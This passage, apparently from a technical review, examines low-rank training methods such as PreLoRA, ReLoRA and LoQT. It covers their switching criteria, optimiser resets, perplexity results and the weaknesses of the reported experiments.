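Once the test passes, PreLoRA gives each layer an adapter of rank 8, 16, 32 or 64. To choose the ranks, it rescales the latest changes in norm across all layers of one kind so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. Values up to 0.25 get rank 8, values up to 0.5 get 16, values up to 0.75 get 32, and the rest get 64. For example, if four layers changed by 0.10%, 0.18%, 0.32% and 0.50%, the rescaled values are 0, 0.2, 0.55 and 1, and the ranks are 8, 8, 32 and 64.

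This rule compares layers only with one another, so the ranks would be the same if all four changes were a hundred times smaller. The algorithm as printed uses signed changes at this step, so the layer whose norm is shrinking fastest gets the smallest rank, even if it is changing more than any other layer.

PreLoRA then trains the dense weights and the adapters together for several epochs before it freezes the dense weights. This is meant to guide the new adapters, which start at random while the model is still far from fully trained. The developers compared joint phases of 5, 10 and 15 epochs and preferred 10. With 15, the loss dropped briefly below that of the fully dense run but rose again after the freeze. The dense weights also grew more and the adapters less, so most of the learning in a long joint phase happens in the dense weights.

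### What PreLoRA achieved

After the switch, the number of trainable weights fell from 300 million to about 30 million. Averaged over the whole run, epochs were 1.5 times as fast, which saved about nine hours over 300 epochs on 64 GPUs. Memory use fell by 20%, but peak memory did not fall, because the joint phase holds the adapters in addition to everything that dense training needs.

The paper also reports three times the throughput. The two speed figures agree if throughput refers to the epochs after the switch, since a run with half its epochs at the old speed and half at three times that speed takes two thirds of the original time. Freezing a matrix removes at most a third of its multiplications, which is not enough to produce a threefold gain. Reduced gradient communication among the 64 GPUs probably accounts for part of it.

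Looser thresholds made training faster but left a higher training loss. The loosest setting sped up training by about 40% and ended with a training loss of about 2.0, while the strictest sped it up by about 28% and ended at about 1.75. Yet the loosest setting had the highest validation accuracy of the three. The stricter settings may have overfit more, since ViT-Large has more than 200 weights per training image and an early switch to adapters limits how much it can memorise. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the difference could also be due to chance.

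The experiments do not show whether the test chooses a good moment to switch, because the developers varied its strictness but never compared it with switching at a fixed epoch, as Pufferfish does. They also combined PreLoRA with ReLoRA, which repeatedly merges and restarts its adapters. After a few dense epochs, this version trained adapters of rank 1,024 and then 256, with about 114 million trainable weights, until the PreLoRA test passed. It was about 42% faster than dense training and kept the validation accuracy.

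In that combined run, even the loosest thresholds led to a joint phase at epochs 200 to 210, whereas the stricter middle thresholds had triggered the switch at around epoch 150 in the ordinary run. The time at which the norms settle therefore depends on how the weights are trained, not only on how much the model has learned.

### Why a steady norm does not mean low-rank updates

A weight vector can change direction without changing length. PreLoRA's measurements hint that this happened, because the dense model's training loss was still falling substantially after epoch 150, when the norms had settled. The dense weights must have kept changing in ways that reduced the loss.

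Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, explain why norms settle. The weights that feed one neuron form a vector. A gradient step is usually close to perpendicular to this vector, so by Pythagoras' theorem it makes the vector slightly longer. Weight decay shortens the vector slightly, in proportion to its length, so the two effects eventually balance.

For AdamW, they work this out for a random walk, in which the gradients are pure noise and the network learns nothing. With learning rate η, decay strength λ and C weights in the vector, the average squared length changes at each step according to

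new length² = (1 − ηλ)² × old length² + η²C.

The length therefore settles at about √(ηC / 2λ), whatever the task. In *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020), Wan, Zhang and colleagues had already proved, under stated assumptions, that when a network with normalisation layers is trained by SGD with weight decay, both the norm of the weights and the angle they turn through at each step settle.

In the same random walk, the weights can move far while their length stays constant. After n steps, the cosine of the angle between the old and new weight vectors is about (1 − ηλ)ⁿ. With a learning rate η of 0.001 and a weight decay λ of 0.1, the cosine is about 0.37 after 10,000 steps, which is an angle of 68 degrees. The difference between the two vectors is then about 12% longer than either of them.

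If every row of a matrix moves in this way, the window update has full rank. ViT-Large has a width of 1,024, and the best rank-64 approximation of a square random matrix of that width captures only about 21% of the sum of its squared singular values. So PreLoRA's test can pass while ordinary training makes full-rank changes that PreLoRA's largest adapter could not reproduce.

Training doesn't move a real network's weights purely at random, but Kosson and colleagues found that the prediction still holds well in practice. With a constant learning rate, the average rotation per step converged to the predicted value in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with normalised weight vectors and in nearly all layers of ResNet-50. In an unmodified GPT-2, the rotation was often still close to the prediction.

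They also built a version of AdamW that fixes the length of each weight vector from the first step and controls only how fast it turns. GPT-2 trained with it reached a loss of 3.18 on web text, the same as with ordinary AdamW. In such a run, PreLoRA's norm condition would be met as soon as there were nine epochs to compare, when the model might have learned very little. Only the loss condition would delay the switch, and at its loosest setting it can be met while the loss is still falling by almost 5% every three epochs.

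A low learning rate can also make a norm look settled while it is still changing. Any excess over the equilibrium length decays over roughly 1/(2ηλ) steps, which is 5,000 steps in the example above and 50,000 if the learning rate is ten times smaller. A norm still far from equilibrium may therefore change by less than 1% per window. In image-network runs with a falling learning rate, Kosson and colleagues saw the norms lag behind their changing equilibrium late in training because the weights could not shrink fast enough.

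None of this shows that PreLoRA's adapters miss anything important. Much of the full-rank movement in a random walk is noise, and a model may lose little if an adapter leaves it out. The evidence for the switch is that accuracy held up fairly well afterward, not that the norm was steady.

### What the other signals can detect

Stable rank has a similar blind spot, because it depends only on the singular values and not on their directions. Three changes to the 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix show how the signals compare with the rank of the change itself:

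| Change to the matrix | Weight norm | Stable rank | Effective rank | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight shrinks by half | Falls 50% | Same | Same | 1,024 |
| The largest singular value doubles | Rises 0.6% | Falls 75% | Falls 0.2% | 1 |
| The outputs turn by 90 degrees, in pairs | Same | Same | Same | 1,024 |

Stable rank can make Cuttlefish switch to low-rank training too late or too early. If a layer's largest singular value doubles, its stable rank changes, so Cuttlefish would keep training dense weights even though a rank-one update would be enough. Rotating the layer's outputs leaves stable rank unchanged, so Cuttlefish would treat the layer as settled during a full-rank change.

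Neither measurement detects whether the weight matrix's directions are still turning, and this matters more for PreLoRA than for Cuttlefish. Cuttlefish needs the matrix to be close to low rank, and stable rank is at least related to that. Both factors also train after the switch, so the kept directions can continue to turn. PreLoRA freezes the dense matrix, and turning the whole matrix would take a full-rank change, which its low-rank adapters cannot make.

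Coquelin, Flügel and colleagues (2024) tracked directions instead. In *Harnessing Orthogonality to Train Low-Rank Neural Networks*, they found that an orthogonal basis within each weight matrix's SVD stabilises during training. Their training method builds on this and lost little accuracy in their benchmarks. Such a signal would detect the turning matrix in the table but not the shrinking one, whose directions stay fixed. The finding need not conflict with constant rotation, since the predicted rotation per step shrinks with the square root of the learning rate.

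*Reversible Foundations* (2026) uses effective rank to guide the training of a 120-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. The effective rank in those blocks was 0.74 of the maximum. The paper uses this figure to judge which form of adapter training suits the model, and states that the weights are not yet low-rank. But effective rank describes the weights, while an adapter limits the change to them. A matrix of high effective rank may need only a low-rank update, and the table shows that one of low effective rank can need a high-rank update.

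The learning rate could also signal when to switch. *Dynamic Rank Adjustment for Accurate and Efficient Neural Network Training* argues that the gap between a dense update and a low-rank one should shrink as the learning rate falls. It therefore recommends placing dense epochs as early as possible in the low-noise phase after the learning rate falls. Cuttlefish switched its convolutional networks to low rank before the first drop in the learning rate, when the gap was still large by this argument.

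A more direct check would take the window update from the last few epochs of dense training, compute its SVD, and measure how much of it a rank-r matrix could capture. This needs one saved copy of the weights and about as much computation as Cuttlefish's existing measurement, but it would still count noise as learning. An earlier method described in the PreLoRA paper avoids this problem by training a dense model and a copy with adapters side by side and comparing their losses. That comes closest to testing whether low rank is good enough, but it requires holding both models in memory at once.

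## ReLoRA: a dense start, then repeated low-rank updates

Cuttlefish and PreLoRA switch to low rank when a measurement settles, whereas ReLoRA switches at a step the researcher picks beforehand and then trains several adapters one after another. Lialin and colleagues tested it on five models with the LLaMA architecture, ranging from 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained each on C4 without repeating any text.

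### The algorithm

1. Train all the weights in the ordinary way. This dense warm-up takes about a quarter of the run, or a third for the largest model.
2. Freeze the matrix W of every attention and feed-forward layer and give each one an adapter sABᵀ of rank 128, where s is a fixed scale, usually one over the rank. The embeddings and normalisation layers keep training in full.
3. Train the adapters, normally for 5,000 steps.
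4. Merge and restart: add sABᵀ to W, fill A with new random numbers and set B to zero.
5. Set the smallest 99% of the entries in Adam's running averages for A and B to zero.
6. Drop the learning rate to zero and raise it, over the next 50 to 100 steps, back to the value on its ordinary falling curve.
7. Repeat from step 3 until the run ends.

The dense warm-up gives the adapters a useful matrix to modify. Hu and colleagues designed the adapter for a trained model, whose frozen matrix is already useful. In a new model, the frozen matrix would stay random until the first merge. Lialin and colleagues found that ReLoRA needs a short dense phase when training starts from random weights. They compared this requirement to the lottery ticket hypothesis that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could learn the task alone. In later work on that hypothesis, the subnetwork had to start from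 weights saved shortly after training began.

The merge does not change the model's output. It replaces W with W + sABᵀ, the matrix the layer was already using. The new adapter adds nothing at first because its B starts at zero, as in LoRA.

ReLoRA needs a higher learning rate than dense training. Lialin and colleagues recommend 1.5 to 2 times the dense rate and call this adjustment crucial, though their own 1.3B run used 1.25 times.

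### Why the sum of the adapters can exceed rank 128

After N adapters, the change to a matrix since the switch is

ΔW = sA₁B₁ᵀ + sA₂B₂ᵀ + … + sA_N B_Nᵀ.

The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so N adapters of rank 128 can give ΔW a rank of up to 128N. A run of 20,000 steps with 5,000 dense steps allows three adapters of 5,000 steps each, which limits the rank to 384. The 350M model is 1,024 wide, so this limit is 37.5% of full rank. Lialin and colleagues also got good results when they merged every 2,000 steps. That schedule allows eight adapters, enough in principle for full rank.

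This is only an upper limit. The sum of two matrices can have a lower rank than either of them, since adding −M to M gives zero, although Weiss and colleagues write that it has at least the rank of the higher-ranked one. As in the earlier example of eight updates, the total rank grows only if each new adapter adds new directions, which is why ReLoRA clears the optimiser's state.

### Clearing the optimiser's state

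Adam's running averages are computed from the old adapter's gradients, so they are out of date after a merge. Lialin and colleagues argue that keeping them would push the new adapter in the same direction as the old one, and training would stay in the same subspace.

Adam's two averages go out of date at very different speeds. With the usual settings, the average of the gradient keeps 90% of its old value at each step, so 99% of the old content is gone after 44 steps. The average of the squared gradient keeps 99.9%, so the same loss takes about 4,600 steps, which is nearly as long as each adapter is trained. The old gradient average could still matter because it sets the direction of each step. B is zero when a new adapter starts, and the first few steps decide which directions the product starts with.

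Lialin and colleagues saw no strong dependence on the exact percentage above 90%, and their conference poster gives 95% instead of 99%. Higher percentages gave slightly better results but sometimes made the loss unstable at a restart.

### Dropping the learning rate

Clearing Adam's averages without lowering the learning rate made training diverge, because Adam did not properly correct for the averages restarting near zero. The size of that correction depends on a counter of the steps since training began. The ReLoRA algorithm as printed clears the averages but not the counter, so Adam applies almost no correction after they are cleared.

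Consider a weight whose gradient stays constant. At k steps after the reset, its step is larger than normal by the factor

(1 − 0.9ᵏ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵏ).

This factor is 3.2 at the first step, 6.5 at the tenth, 4.5 at the fiftieth and 3.2 at the hundredth. Raising the learning rate over 100 steps reduces the tenth step to about two thirds of its normal size, but steps are still about three times their normal size when the rate is back on its curve, and 1.3 times after 1,000 steps. This may explain some of the instability at restarts. Lialin and colleagues report that the learning rate can rise over as few as 50 steps if only part of the optimiser state is cleared, whereas a completely new optimiser needs hundreds.

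### Perplexity from 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters

Lialin and colleagues compared ReLoRA with the dense model, a smaller dense model with as many weights as ReLoRA trains after the switch, and plain LoRA with a single adapter.

| Perplexity | 60M | 130M | 250M | 350M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 33.81 | 23.65 | 22.39 | 18.66 | 16.83 |
| Smaller dense control | 36.52 | 27.30 | 25.43 | 23.65 | 21.73 |
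| LoRA, no dense warm-up | 47.44 | 34.17 | 36.60 | 57.11 | – |
| LoRA after the same dense warm-up | 34.73 | 25.46 | 22.86 | 19.73 | 18.23 |
| ReLoRA | 34.46 | 25.04 | 22.48 | 19.32 | 17.27 |
| Weights trained after the switch, in millions | 43 | 72 | 99 | 125 | 250 |

ReLoRA came second to dense training at every size, between 0.4% and 6% behind. Lialin and colleagues also fine-tuned the 350M models on eight of the nine language tasks in GLUE. The densely pre-trained model averaged 73.54, the ReLoRA model 73.14, and a model without pre-training 54.68. The ReLoRA model scored higher than the dense one on five of the eight tasks.

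The smaller dense control is a weak baseline. It has as many trainable weights as ReLoRA, but the finished ReLoRA model is several times larger. The control for the 1.3B model needs about a fifth of the arithmetic per token, so with equal compute it could have trained on about five times as much text. ReLoRA also trains every weight during its dense warm-up. The 130M model had already reached a perplexity of 27.03 by the end of that warm-up, better than the control's final 27.30.

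One control figure is also suspicious. The control for the 350M model is a dense 130M model with a perplexity of 23.65, exactly the same as the dense model in the 130M column. Yet the table lists 6.8 billion tokens of text for the control and 2.6 billion for the other model. More text should have lowered the perplexity, so Lialin and colleagues may have entered the same run twice. If so, a properly trained control would have had a perplexity closer to ReLoRA's.

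LoRA after the same dense warm-up is a much better test of the restarts, because the two methods differ only after the switch. At 1.3B, intermediate results show how the gap between them develops:

| Perplexity at 1.3B | 15,000 steps | 20,000 steps | 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 17.67 | 17.00 | 16.83 |
| LoRA after a dense warm-up | 18.50 | 18.38 | 18.23 |
| ReLoRA | 17.94 | 17.64 | 17.27 |

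Plain LoRA hardly improved over the second half of the run. Its loss reduction was 30% of dense training's, and ReLoRA's was 78%. This supports the idea that a series of adapters can keep learning after a single adapter has reached the limit of what it can learn.

However, ReLoRA's lead at 15,000 steps is odd. The dense warm-up ended at step 10,000, so with merges every 5,000 steps, ReLoRA and LoRA should have been almost identical until step 15,000. Either the ReLoRA run merged more often or it differed from the LoRA run in some other setting, such as the learning rate.

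In the same table, the dense model had a perplexity of 17.00 after 20,000 steps, which ReLoRA did not match in 30,000. ReLoRA's run took only 9% less time than the full dense run on the same eight GPUs, so stopping dense training a third early would have given a better model sooner.

### What each part contributes

Lialin and colleagues switched the parts on and off in the 130M model:

| Merge and restart | Optimiser state cleared | Learning rate dropped | Dense warm-up | Perplexity |
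|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | 34.17 |
| Yes | No | No | No | 34.25 |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | diverged |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | 34.29 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 29.77 |
| No | No | No | Yes | 25.46 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 25.04 |
| Dense training throughout | | | | 23.65 |

Merging alone did not improve results, and neither did merging with a drop in the learning rate. Results improved only when the optimizer's running averages were reset as well. This fits the argument that a new adapter trained with the old averages returns to the old subspace.

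Most of ReLoRA's improvement over plain LoRA comes from the dense warm-up. Plain LoRA without the warm-up has a loss 0.368 higher than dense training. The restarts alone close 37% of this gap, the warm-up alone closes 80%, and both together close 84%. The restarts lower the loss by 0.138 when low-rank training starts from random weights, but by only 0.017 after a dense warm-up.

The network had reached much of its final quality before any adapters were added. Its perplexity was 27.03 at the switch. Continued dense training lowered this to 23.65, ReLoRA to 25.04 and plain LoRA to 25.46. Measured by loss, ReLoRA achieved 57% of the improvement from continued dense training, and plain LoRA achieved 45%. Some of this improvement probably came from the falling learning rate and from the embeddings and normalisation layers, which were still trained in full. The ablation has no run that trained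 only those layers after the switch.

It also has no run that clears the optimizer's averages and drops the learning rate without merging. Some of the gain from restarts could therefore come from the resets rather than the extra rank. Glentis and colleagues later improved factorised models by combining similar resets with rebalancing of the factors, without adding rank.

With a shorter dense warm-up, more of the training depends on the restarts. In an appendix, Lialin and colleagues describe a model of unstated size that switched to low-rank updates after 2,000 steps. ReLoRA reached a perplexity of 23.64 and plain LoRA 25.08, a difference of 0.059 in the loss. Both did worse than dense training.

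It is unclear what share of training the dense warm-up took for the 250M and 350M models. Their plots run to 20,000 steps, so the 5,000 dense steps would be a quarter of the run. But the batch size and amount of text listed in the paper imply about 11,500 steps, which would make the dense warm-up 43% of the run.

### Do restarts help larger models more?

Lialin and colleagues concluded that ReLoRA becomes more efficient as models grow. One way to check is to ask how much of the gap that plain LoRA leaves after the dense warm-up is closed by the restarts. The gaps below are differences in loss, or log perplexity, from the dense model of the same size:

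| Model | Rank 128 as a share of the width | Gap, LoRA | Gap, ReLoRA | Lowering of the loss by restarts | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 25% | 0.027 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 29% |
| 130M | 17% | 0.074 | 0.057 | 0.017 | 23% |
| 250M | 17% | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.017 | 81% |
| 350M | 13% | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.021 | 38% |
| 1.3B | 6% | 0.080 | 0.026 | 0.054 | 68% |

The share is highest at 250M, drops by half at 350M and rises again at 1.3B. The 250M figure is sensitive to small changes in perplexity because the gap there is so small. If ReLoRA's perplexity had been 0.1 higher, the share would have been 59% instead of 81%. ReLoRA's distance from dense training is largest at 130M and smallest at 250M, so it does not shrink steadily with size either.

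Restarts lower the loss by as much or more at each larger model size. The adapters had rank 128 in every model, so a single adapter covered a quarter of the width in the smallest model and a sixteenth in the largest. Restarts may help larger models more simply because one adapter covers less of a wide layer. The largest model also trained for the most steps, and its result is the best of several ReLoRA runs with different dense warm-ups, so it looks somewhat better than a typical run would.

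The ReLoRA paper's five comparisons don't settle whether restarts help, because Shivagunde and colleagues list it among the papers that rest on one run per method. *LoQT* (Loeschcke, Toftrup and colleagues, 2024) trained dense models of similar sizes three times each, and its standard errors imply that perplexity varies from run to run by about 0.4 at 60M, 0.05 at 130M and 0.3 at 350M. Restarts lowered perplexity by 0.27, 0.42 and 0.41 at those sizes, so the gains at 60M and 350M could be chance if taken alone, while the one at 130M is probably real. The largest gain was 0.96, at 1.3B. All five gains point the same way, which is some further evidence that restarts help.

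### The spectra of the learned updates

Lialin and colleagues tested whether a series of adapters makes a high-rank change by subtracting the weights at the switch from the final weights and computing the singular values of the difference. They compared ReLoRA, plain LoRA and dense training this way on the 350M model, between steps 5,000 and 20,000.

Most of plain LoRA's singular values were zero, and a noticeable number were very high, above 1.5. ReLoRA had many more values between 0.1 and 1.0, and its distribution looked more like that of dense training. Its number of values above 0.1 was also closer to the dense count. Results were similar for the 130M model.

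Part of this result follows from the design. A single adapter of rank 128 can change the weights in at most 128 directions, so at least 896 of the 1,024 singular values of its update must be zero. Three adapters can spread the change over 384 directions, which explains why ReLoRA has fewer extreme values, but they still leave at least 640 at zero. Dense training has no such limit. The comparison is also by eye, and the count depends on the scale of the updates, which increases with the learning rate.

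ReLoRA and dense training could change a layer in entirely different directions and still have matching spectra, so similar spectra do not mean that the updates are similar.

### The rank of the adapters

If ReLoRA's remaining gap to dense training came from the low rank of its adapters, a higher rank should close it. Lialin and colleagues tested this on a 1.3B-parameter model with layers 2,048 wide. They switched from dense training to ReLoRA after 5,000 steps, when the loss was still changing quickly and any difference would be easy to see, and trained for 10,000 more. Rank 128 gave a perplexity of 19.16 and rank 512 gave 19.00.

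The dense model had reached a perplexity of 17.67 by the same step, so quadrupling the rank closed only about a tenth of the gap in loss. A longer dense warm-up helped far more. The rank-128 run that switched after 10,000 steps had a perplexity of 17.94 at this point. The contrast is large, though the two runs may have differed in other settings.

Extra rank in each step hardly helped, which supports the claim that low-rank steps are enough for a stretch of training. The result fits less well with the explanation that restarts work by raising the rank of the total change above 128, because rank 512 should then have helped in much the same way. The paper does not compare ReLoRA with a single adapter of rank 384 trained without restarts, which has the same limit on total rank. That comparison would show whether restarts help by raising the total rank or for some other reason.

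### Merging too often

Very frequent restarts made the results worse, although Lialin and colleagues expected more frequent merging, which allows a higher total rank, to work better. Each restart requires 50 to 100 steps at a reduced learning rate and leaves Adam with almost no gradient history.

They then tried a version called Online ReLoRA, which merges the adapters about every 100 steps but clears the optimiser's state only every 2,000 to 5,000 steps. It avoids most of the cost of restarting, yet it also did worse than ordinary ReLoRA:

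| Perplexity | 250M, after 15,000 steps | 1.3B, after 25,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLoRA | 27.66 | 17.36 |
| Online ReLoRA | 29.31 | 17.80 |

The 250M figures are far above the 22.48 that ReLoRA reached at the end of its main run, so this test probably used different settings.

Lialin and colleagues call the result unexpected, but their own account of the optimiser predicts it. Between resets, its averages still refer to earlier adapters, so each new adapter tends to return to the old subspace and the total rank need not grow. After each merge, the old gradient average adds about nine steps' worth of movement in total. That is negligible for an adapter that trains for 5,000 steps, but it is 9% of the training for one that lasts 100.

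Rounding may add to the problem. The experiments used bfloat16, which has eight significant binary digits. If the frozen weights were also stored in this format, a merge would lose any change smaller than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight it modifies, and 100 steps may produce many changes that small. Loeschcke and colleagues had a more severe form of this problem with weights compressed to four bits. As the learning rate fell, the updates became too small to register and the loss stopped improving early. They solved this by lengthening the intervals between merges during training.

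### Later uses at larger scale

Lialin and colleagues hoped to apply ReLoRA to larger models and to continued pre-training, which means training an existing model further on general or specialised text. The larger uses that followed are continued pre-training. They start from a finished model, so all of that model's earlier training serves as the dense warm-up.

*Thai Financial Domain Adaptation of THaLLE* (2024) describes how KBTG Labs, the research arm of a Thai banking group, used ReLoRA to adapt the open model Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Thai finance. The team trained adapters in six stages, with two stages each on study materials, worked questions and answers, and pairs of better and worse answers. The model scored 72%, 72% and 84% on practice papers for the three levels of a licensing exam, where the pass mark is 70%. These scores are weak evidence about ReLoRA itself, because the study materials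 came to only 1.4 million tokens and the paper does not compare ReLoRA with a single adapter.

Direct comparisons on finished models have gone against ReLoRA. When Lialin and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of T5, a language model from Google, on GLUE, ReLoRA averaged 84.57 and 87.47, and plain LoRA 85.18 and 87.99. *MoRA* (2024) tested continued pre-training on biomedical and financial text, which should favour a high-rank update because the model has to take in new knowledge:

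| Average score | Biomedicine, rank 8 | Biomedicine, rank 256 | Finance, rank 8 | Finance, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 52.3 | 54.1 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
| ReLoRA | 46.3 | 52.9 | 61.0 | 57.9 |
| MoRA | 53.3 | 55.4 | 67.1 | 68.7 |

Training all the weights gave 56.4 in biomedicine and 69.6 in finance. The paper's own method, MoRA, replaces the two thin matrices with one small square matrix and fixed rules for shrinking the input and expanding the output. In a layer 4,096 wide, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 weights, and the same number fills a 256 × 256 matrix, whose rank can be as high as 256. MoRA's better scores suggest that a higher-rank update does help here, so ReLoRA's poor scores probably come from its restarts. The paper tried only two merge intervals, 1,000 and 2,000 steps, and a longer one might have done less harm.

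Developers who start from a finished model can skip ReLoRA's dense phase, as the fine-tuning tool Axolotl does. Its documentation page *monkeypatch.relora* describes ReLoRA without the initial full training, with a choice between clearing the smallest entries of the optimiser's state and clearing random ones. Other developers use no restarts at all. For *Soro* (2026), a Tajik version of Google's Gemma 3, the developers continued pre-training the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models with ordinary LoRA adapters of rank 128 and 64. They chose ranks that are high for fine-tuning because the models had to learn a language, and they also trained the embeddings in full.

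LoQT (Loeschcke and colleagues) pre-trains from random weights with repeated merges but no dense warm-up. At each restart, it computes the gradient of W on one batch and uses the gradient's top r singular directions as a fixed matrix P, rather than initializing the new adapter randomly. It trains only the other factor, B. The layer computes with W + PB, so the gradient for B is PᵀG, where G is the gradient for W. Training B is therefore the same as training W with gradients projected onto P, as in GaLore.

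LoQT reached perplexities of 33.98, 24.57, 19.12 and 15.55 at 60M, 130M, 350M and 1B parameters, compared with 33.32, 24.51, 18.87 and 15.56 for dense training. An adapter that starts in the directions where the loss currently falls fastest may therefore not need the dense phase that a randomly initialized one does. However, the dense baseline of 15.56 at 1B is the same as in the GaLore paper, and Glentis and colleagues later trained a dense model of that size to 13.97.

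## ReLoRA without the dense start

In the ablation by Lialin and colleagues, removing ReLoRA's dense warm-up raised the 130M model's perplexity from 25.04 to 29.77. Later researchers often left it out anyway. Saving memory is a good reason to do so, because a method meant for machines with less memory can't rely on dense training. Zhao and colleagues left it out in the GaLore paper and called this a fair comparison.

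### Small models at rank 16

Weiss and colleagues used ReLoRA to train models of 11 and 66 million parameters from random weights. Small models tend to use the available directions in their weight matrices poorly. Restarts could help by adding new directions, or hurt by restricting the updates further.

They trained a dense model and a ReLoRA model at each size, both of the LLaMA design with 12 layers. The layers were 96 numbers wide in the smaller models and 384 in the larger ones. Each run took 20,000 steps and covered 41.9 billion tokens of Dolma, an open collection of English text. That is about 35 times as much text as the 60M models of Lialin and colleagues saw. The settings also differed from the original ones in several ways:

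| Setting | ReLoRA as published | The rank-16 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Dense warm-up | A quarter to a third of the run | None |
| Adapter rank | 128 | 16 |
| Steps per adapter | 2,000 to 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Learning rate | 1.5 to 2 times the dense rate | Same as the dense rate |
| Scale of the adapter's product | Usually 1 / rank | 2 |
| Entries of Adam's averages cleared at a restart | The smallest 99% | A random 99% |

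The unchanged learning rate makes the adapters learn more slowly than recommended, but the larger scale speeds them up, so the steps were not necessarily too small. Weiss and colleagues omitted the dense warm-up to study the low-rank phase alone and to save compute. They described the warm-up as 20,000 steps long, which would have doubled their run, but it took at most 10,000 in the original experiments.

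ReLoRA restricts training much more in the larger model than in the smaller one. ReLoRA and dense training both train the embeddings in full, and these make up 86% of the weights in the smaller dense model and 60% in the larger. In the remaining layers, ReLoRA trains 0.4 million adapter weights in place of 1.6 million dense weights in the smaller model (about 25%), and 1.6 million in place of 26 million in the larger (6%). Ten adapters of rank 16 can also change a matrix in at most 160 directions, which is enough for the smaller model's width of 96 but only 42% of the larger model's width of 384.

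### Loss, perplexity and grammar

ReLoRA performed almost the same as dense training at 11 million parameters and clearly worse at 66 million, with a larger gap in training loss than in perplexity. Weiss and colleagues plot these results as curves and give no final figures. They measured perplexity on Paloma, a test set that covers 546 kinds of English text and computer code. ReLoRA's loss jumped slightly at each restart and recovered quickly.

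The comparison at the smaller size is shaky because the dense model's perplexity deviated from its expected trajectory. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the dense run converged to a poor solution. They ran each model only once, so they could not tell whether ReLoRA was more stable or the dense run did poorly by chance.

ReLoRA did even worse on BLiMP, a grammar test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable. For example, "There was bound to be a fish escaping" is acceptable, but "There was unable to be a fish escaping" is not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

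Weiss and colleagues report that the dense models' lead on BLiMP is significant at the 10⁻¹⁰ level. With 67,000 sentence pairs, a lead of about 1.5 percentage points is enough to reach that level. The test accounts for chance in the choice of sentence pairs, but not for how much the score would change if they retrained the model from another random start.

### Effective rank and condition number

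To explain the gap, Weiss and colleagues measured the matrices that each layer uses to add its output to the residual stream. For attention, they measured the product of two such matrices.

The effective rank of the dense models' weights stayed flat during training, while the ReLoRA models' was generally lower and declined steadily. In the smaller model's attention matrices, however, the two methods gave nearly the same effective rank. One of those two matrices is only 96 × 32, so a single rank-16 adapter can supply half of its maximum rank.

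The decline could have a simple cause. The frozen random matrix starts with fairly even singular values, and each merge adds at most 16 directions to it, whereas dense training can adjust every direction at once. If the added directions grow stronger than the rest, the singular values become less even and effective rank falls.

Weiss and colleagues also found a lower effective rank in ReLoRA's updates, but this is partly because they compared different quantities. They measured gradients for the dense models, which can have full rank, and the adapter's weights for ReLoRA, whose effective rank cannot exceed 16, or 4% of the larger model's width.

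The third measurement was the condition number, the largest singular value of a matrix divided by the smallest. ReLoRA's weight matrices had higher condition numbers than the dense ones in the feed-forward layers of both models and in the attention layers of the larger one. The condition numbers of its updates were very high early in training, then moved towards the dense values.

Weiss and colleagues concluded, on weak evidence, that ReLoRA makes a model more sensitive to small changes in its input and increases rounding errors, with up to eight more digits lost in the larger model. The rule that links the condition number to lost digits applies to solving a system of linear equations, and a transformer only multiplies by its matrices. A matrix with singular values 1 and 0.00000001 has a condition number of 100 million, yet it never enlarges a change in the input. In any layer wider than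 16, the product of a rank-16 adapter also has some singular values of exactly zero, so its true condition number is infinite. If Weiss and colleagues measured that product, the finite values they found came from rounding in the measurement.

Low rank by itself is also a doubtful explanation for the poor results, since CoLA nearly matched dense training with much lower-rank updates.

Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues (2025), in *Pico*, describe the training code behind these runs and use ReLoRA as an example. They suggest that repeated restarts make the gradients less stable, and propose penalising high condition numbers, adjusting the rank during training or changing the restart schedule. Weiss and colleagues propose combining adapters with occasional dense updates. ReLoRA as published already does a simple version of this, with all its dense updates at the start.

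### The saving in GPU hours

Weiss and colleagues compared computing cost in GPU hours, the number of processors multiplied by the hours they ran:

| Model | Dense | ReLoRA | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11M | 847.37 | 732.70 | 13.5% |
| 66M | 980.56 | 863.47 | 11.9% |

Weiss and colleagues give the second saving as 14.7% in their text, but the hours in their table work out to 11.9%. They note that the comparison is not exact, because the dense runs used 16 GPUs and the ReLoRA runs used four, and the ReLoRA runs stopped more often to save and evaluate the model.

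The dense figures in the *Pico* paper show how loose it is. Diehl Martinez and colleagues report 4,926 and 5,645 GPU hours for 125,000 steps of dense training at nearly the same two sizes, which scales to about 788 and 903 hours for 20,000 steps. Against those baselines, ReLoRA would have saved only 7% and 4%.

Arithmetic also takes up little of the time in this setup. A dense model of 570 million parameters needed only 1.5 times as many GPU hours as the 11M model. The code streams its training text over the internet, which makes loading a batch 80% to 100% slower than loading it from a local disk. Such delays can hide or exaggerate the savings from low-rank training.

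### Five methods against dense training

Shivagunde and colleagues ran ReLoRA without a dense warm-up alongside four other methods at 60, 130 and 350 million parameters. Three of the four researchers are also authors of the original ReLoRA paper. They trained on C4 with rank 128 at the smallest size and 256 at the other two, and took the remaining settings from each method's own paper. The final perplexities were:

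| Size | Dense | ReLoRA, no dense warm-up | SLTrain | CoLA | GaLore | Fira |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 34.12 | 42.76 | 35.71 | 33.47 | 34.91 | 31.13 |
| 130M | 25.09 | 35.88 | 26.48 | 25.79 | 25.62 | 23.18 |
| 350M | 19.43 | 29.99 | 20.64 | 19.58 | 19.87 | 17.40 |

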